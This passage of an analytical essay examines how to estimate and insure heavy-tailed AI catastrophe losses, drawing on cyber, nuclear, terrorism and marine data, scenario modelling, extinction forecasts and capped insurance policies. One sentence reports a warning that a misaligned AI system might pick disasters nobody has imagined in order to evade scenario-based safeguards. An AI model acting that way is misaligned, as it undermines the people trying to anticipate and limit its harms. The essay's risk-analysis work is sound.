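The older machine's records may hardly affect the mean, because almost all of it can come from the two numbers that experts chose. Suppose that ordinary failures cost $10,000 on average and that one failure in 10,000 is extreme, costing more than $10 million. If the extreme failures have α = 0.6 and the ceiling is one year of world output, they cost $15 billion on average, as in the earlier example of money losses. They add $1.5 million to the average cost of a failure, 150 times as much as the ordinary failures do.

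An analyst could instead take ξ from a hazard with better data. Cyber losses are an obvious candidate, because one flaw in widely used software can hit thousands of companies at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, looked for such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The best list of cyber catastrophes covers only 24 events in 30 years, so they added "cyber kittens", events that hit at least two organisations but cost less than $1 billion. They used a language model to sort the claims and found more than 150 cyber kittens and four catastrophes. A manual check of 600 claims found only four errors.

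The claims didn't show the total loss from each event, so Henderson and colleagues measured severity by the number of organisations that filed a claim, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from each year. A power law fitted well (p = 0.52). Its density exponent was 1.74, which gives a tail exponent α of 0.74, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer (10^0.74). (One equation in the paper prints the power as −1.74, but the result follows from −0.74.) A log-normal and a power law with a cut-off fitted slightly better, though not significantly, so the shape of the tail further out remains uncertain.

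The exponent for victims may also differ from the exponent for money. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger. If losses were proportional to the number of victims raised to the power 0.7, α for money would be 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, and the mean loss would be finite even without a ceiling.

They then extrapolated from the largest event in their data, the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer software MOVEit. They estimate that an event 100 times as large would happen every 206 years on average, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and would cost about $200 billion. They argue that insurance markets could cope, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more.

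The figure of 206 years is too reassuring. Henderson and colleagues fitted the tail to 10,000 resampled data sets and averaged the waiting times, but the yearly probabilities matter more for expected losses. If half of the fits implied one event every 20 years and half implied one every 400, the average waiting time would be 210 years, but the average yearly probability would be 2.6%, or one event every 38 years. Their waiting time of 906 years for an event 1,000 times as large as MOVEit is also too short to be consistent with their other results, which imply at least 1,700 years.

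Nuclear power is a useful comparison because serious accidents are few and people disagree about what they cost. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette compiled 174 accidents since 1946. They estimated α at 0.55 for losses after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The Fukushima disaster alone made up 60% of all the damage in their list, and they estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly within 50 years. A year later, with 216 events, they revised the 50 years to between 60 and 150. They also found that Fukushima would need a severity rating of about 11 to match its cost, but the official scale stops at 7, so nuclear severity ratings have the same problem as those for AI.

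Albrecher and Beirlant give a third example, large liability claims in shipping, where ξ is between 0.8 and 1.1, so the mean may not exist. The table shows what each exponent would imply for AI losses above $10 million, capped at one year of world output.

| Source of the exponent | α | Mean AI loss above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents since 1979 | 0.55 | $31 billion |
| Cyber events with several victims | 0.74 | $2.4 billion |
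| Marine liability claims | 0.91 to 1.25 | $50 million to $360 million |

The highest mean is more than 600 times the lowest. Even with enough data to estimate the exponent for shipping or cyberattack losses precisely, we still wouldn't know which of them AI losses resemble. Cyber losses seem the closest match for AI agents that break into computer systems, though these agents' attacks might spread differently from those in the claims data.

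### A probability instead of a mean

Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) estimated a probability instead of a mean in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They used the worldwide record of terrorist attacks since 1968 to estimate how likely it had been that at least one would be as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York. That attack killed 2,749 people, several times as many as any other in the data.

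They drew new data sets at random from the recorded attacks, fitted a curve to the tail of each, calculated the chance of at least one attack that large, and averaged the results. Then they repeated this with different curves, including a power law and a log-normal. The estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, so the attack was unlikely but not extremely so.

A rough calculation shows where the higher figures come from. About 1,000 of the attacks killed at least ten people, and α for those attacks is about 1.4. The chance that a given one of them kills at least 2,749 people is (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. Over 1,000 attacks, the chance of at least one that deadly is 1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^1000, or about 32%.

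The calculation needs no ceiling, and it is less sensitive to uncertainty about α. In the invented record of 20 AI incidents, α was 0.6 with a standard error of 0.13. If α is exactly 0.6, the chance that at least one of the next 20 incidents will kill more than a million people is 2%. Averaging over the uncertainty in α raises that chance to about 5%. The 95% range is very wide, from 0.1% to about a third, but the range for the shadow mean was almost 30 times wider.

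Averaging this way is better than relying on the best-fitting exponent, because it gives weight to heavier tails that are consistent with the data. But it still assumes that one of the fitted curves continues far beyond the largest recorded event. A government could use the result to decide whether to prepare for a million deaths, but an insurer couldn't use it to set a premium, because the premium also depends on how far above a million the toll might go.

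### Scenarios and expert judgement

Insurers in the United States already estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. The government sent them a scenario for its terrorism insurance programme in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction, and the insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

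*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this routinely for AI. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. Multiplying the two gives an expected yearly loss for each type of event, and the total covers both imagined and observed types. A scenario with a yearly chance of 1 in 50 and a loss of $5 billion adds $100 million a year to the total, while one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $200 billion adds $200 million.

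The model assumes that the mean severity is finite. A ceiling would justify that assumption, but it wouldn't help an underwriter estimate the mean. In the invented record, half of the incidents above the threshold kill fewer than 32 people, while the shadow mean is 82,000 deaths. Underwriters who picture a typical version of a disaster could therefore give a figure thousands of times too low, even if they understand the scenario perfectly.

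Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that analysts who don't speculate will underestimate the risk. But the proof measures these analysts' error against the speculators' own estimates, so it assumes those estimates are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues later allow for mistakes, but assume that these average out to zero. They admit that without an observed catastrophe there is "no reality check". If all the underwriters shared the same bias, further rounds would not remove it.

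Separating the writers from the underwriters is still a sensible precaution, since people who have just invented a frightening story may be poor judges of its probability. The method's greatest strength is that it can cover a catastrophe whose cause is absent from the incident record, which no fitted tail can do. It can't cover disasters that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system might choose those, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

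In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues want each scenario to trace every step from the source of the danger to the final harm, with a probability for each step and an estimate of the harm at the end. They object that AI developers mostly measure what a model can do, which is only one input to such a calculation. Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

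Suppose criminals attempt ten large cyberattacks a year. An AI system gives them useful help in 20% of the attempts, 10% of the AI-assisted attacks get through the defences, and in 5% of the attacks that get through, the damage spreads out of control. Multiplying gives 0.01 disasters a year, or one a century. If each of the three percentages were twice as high, there would be one every 12 or 13 years.

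The steps may also depend on one another. A group skilled enough to get through the defences is probably better than average at spreading the damage, so multiplying the average percentages would give an answer that is too low. Touzet and colleagues recommend statistical tools that allow for such links. Experts would still have to judge how strong the links are, and those judgements matter most for the worst outcomes, in which several safeguards fail together.

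Touzet and colleagues also looked at five other fields, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probability estimates with strict guarantees against the worst failures. Such a guarantee would make the tail estimate less important, but AI developers can't yet offer one because they don't understand well enough how their models work.

Forecasts of extinction leave out the intermediate steps. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. *How do you price the end of the world?*, published by Semafor, reports that one of the company's researchers put it above 10%. Such a forecast gives the probability of only one outcome, the death of everyone alive. A 10% chance of 8.3 billion deaths is an expected toll of 830 million,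 about the same as 10,000 incidents with the invented record's shadow mean. Anyone who accepts the forecast has little reason to estimate a tail from small incidents, because extinction accounts for most of the expected deaths.

Asking forecasters about more than one level of severity gives a better picture. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, describes a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave about 2% and 0.4%. The experts' estimates are six to eight times higher, but the two groups differ much less on how often a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone, which is about one in four for the experts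 and one in six for the superforecasters.

### How insurers limit what they can't price

Insurers sometimes have to set a price without a single data point, as Albrecher and Beirlant note. They can combine expert opinion with data from related risks, but their main protection is a limit on what they pay. If an insurer covers the part of a loss between M and M + C, its expected payout per loss is

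∫ P(X > z) dz, from z = M to z = M + C

This cannot be more than C, so it is finite even if the mean loss is infinite. The table shows the effect for losses above $10 million when a policy covers the part between $10 million and $50 million. It uses the 95% range for α from the record of 20 incidents, again with one year of world output as the ceiling.

| α | Insurer's expected payout per loss | Shadow mean of the whole loss |
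|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | $29 million | $660 billion |
| 0.60 | $23 million | $15 billion |
| 0.86 | $18 million | $600 million |

The shadow mean varies by a factor of about 1,100, but the insurer's payout varies by a factor of only 1.6. An insurer that knows roughly how often such losses happen can therefore price the policy without determining how heavy the tail is. But at α = 0.6, the policy covers less than 0.2% of the expected loss.

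The limits on real AI policies are about this size. Allen reports that specialist AI insurers cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. More than 60 ordinary insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and US state regulators have approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage. An approved exclusion allows an insurer to refuse cover but doesn't require it to, so these figures don't show how many customers have already lost cover.

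Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than the whole insurance industry can pay, Nolan reports. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to mention every serious risk, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a much smaller loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without any upper limit, a kind of risk that insurers refuse.

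Losses above the limits fall on the developer, its customers, the victims or taxpayers. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) suggests a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI, argues that companies liable for one another's disasters would have good reason to study the risks and insist on safeguards. Allen proposes that the federal government cover catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders at once, as it does for terrorism.

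After the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, Trout recalls, they restricted terrorism cover so sharply that construction projects stalled and the government had to step in. If insurers restricted AI cover in the same way, a public guarantee would keep businesses insured, but taxpayers would bear the part of the loss that nobody knows how to estimate.

### Which inputs could later evidence prove wrong?

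Every method combines some inputs that ordinary experience can correct with others that only a catastrophe could test.

| Method | Inputs that evidence could correct | Inputs that only a very large event could test |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mean | The exponent among moderate incidents | Whether the same exponent holds up to the ceiling |
| Lookalike distribution | The cost of ordinary failures and the share that are extreme | How costly extreme failures can become |
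| Tail from another hazard | The exponent for that hazard | Whether AI catastrophes share it |
| Average over fitted tails | How well each curve fits recorded events | Which curve holds beyond the largest of them |
| Scenarios | The probabilities of the early steps | The final loss |
| Extinction forecast | The forecaster's record on other questions | The probability of extinction |
| Capped insurance | The frequency of claims and the payouts within the limit | The loss above the limit |

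Even the inputs in the middle column can take a long time to check. Suppose experts say that one failure in 10,000 is extreme. An analyst would have to see about 30,000 failures without an extreme one before the chance of such a run, if the experts were right, fell to 5%. Learning how severe the extreme failures are would take far longer.

Evidence can show that an estimate of tail risk is too low much sooner than it can show that one is too high. Henderson and colleagues expect a cyber event ten times as large as MOVEit about every 28 years. If they are right, the chance of three such events within a decade is less than 1%, so seeing three would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. A decade with none has a chance of about 70% and would be almost no evidence that the estimate is too high.

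Past losses cast some doubt on their estimate. If the MOVEit attack cost $1 billion, the model implies about one event at least ten times as costly since 1998, but the list of cyber catastrophes contains nine. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses on the list occurred between 1998 and 2004, and that the number of victims is only a loose guide to the cost. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the case for extrapolating from five years of victim counts to the next two centuries.

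Nuclear power shows that experience can settle a dispute about how often incidents happen. In the 1970s, according to Trout, insurers expected one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a US government report put it at one in every 20,000. A fleet of 100 reactors reaches 400 reactor-years in four years, so the two estimates soon implied very different numbers of incidents. Trout judges that only the insurers had the right order of magnitude. But their success in estimating frequency doesn't show that they could have predicted the cost of the worst incident.

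Scenarios have an advantage here because people can test each step separately. By December 2026, two AI models had broken into a well-defended company network in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulation. An expert who had said early that year that no model could do this would have had to revise the probability of that step. The result doesn't show how often criminals would succeed against real defenders or how much damage would follow.

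Forecasts of extinction are the hardest to correct, because nobody would be left to compare them after an extinction, and survival is only weak evidence for the lower forecast. Suppose that one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by some date and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives past that date, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 0.999 to 0.9, or 1.11 to 1.

Insurers would normally supply some of the missing evidence, because they record the date, cause and cost of every claim they pay. An insurer that excludes AI losses has no such claims to record. As more insurers exclude these losses, it will take longer to collect the data they say they need before they can cover them again.
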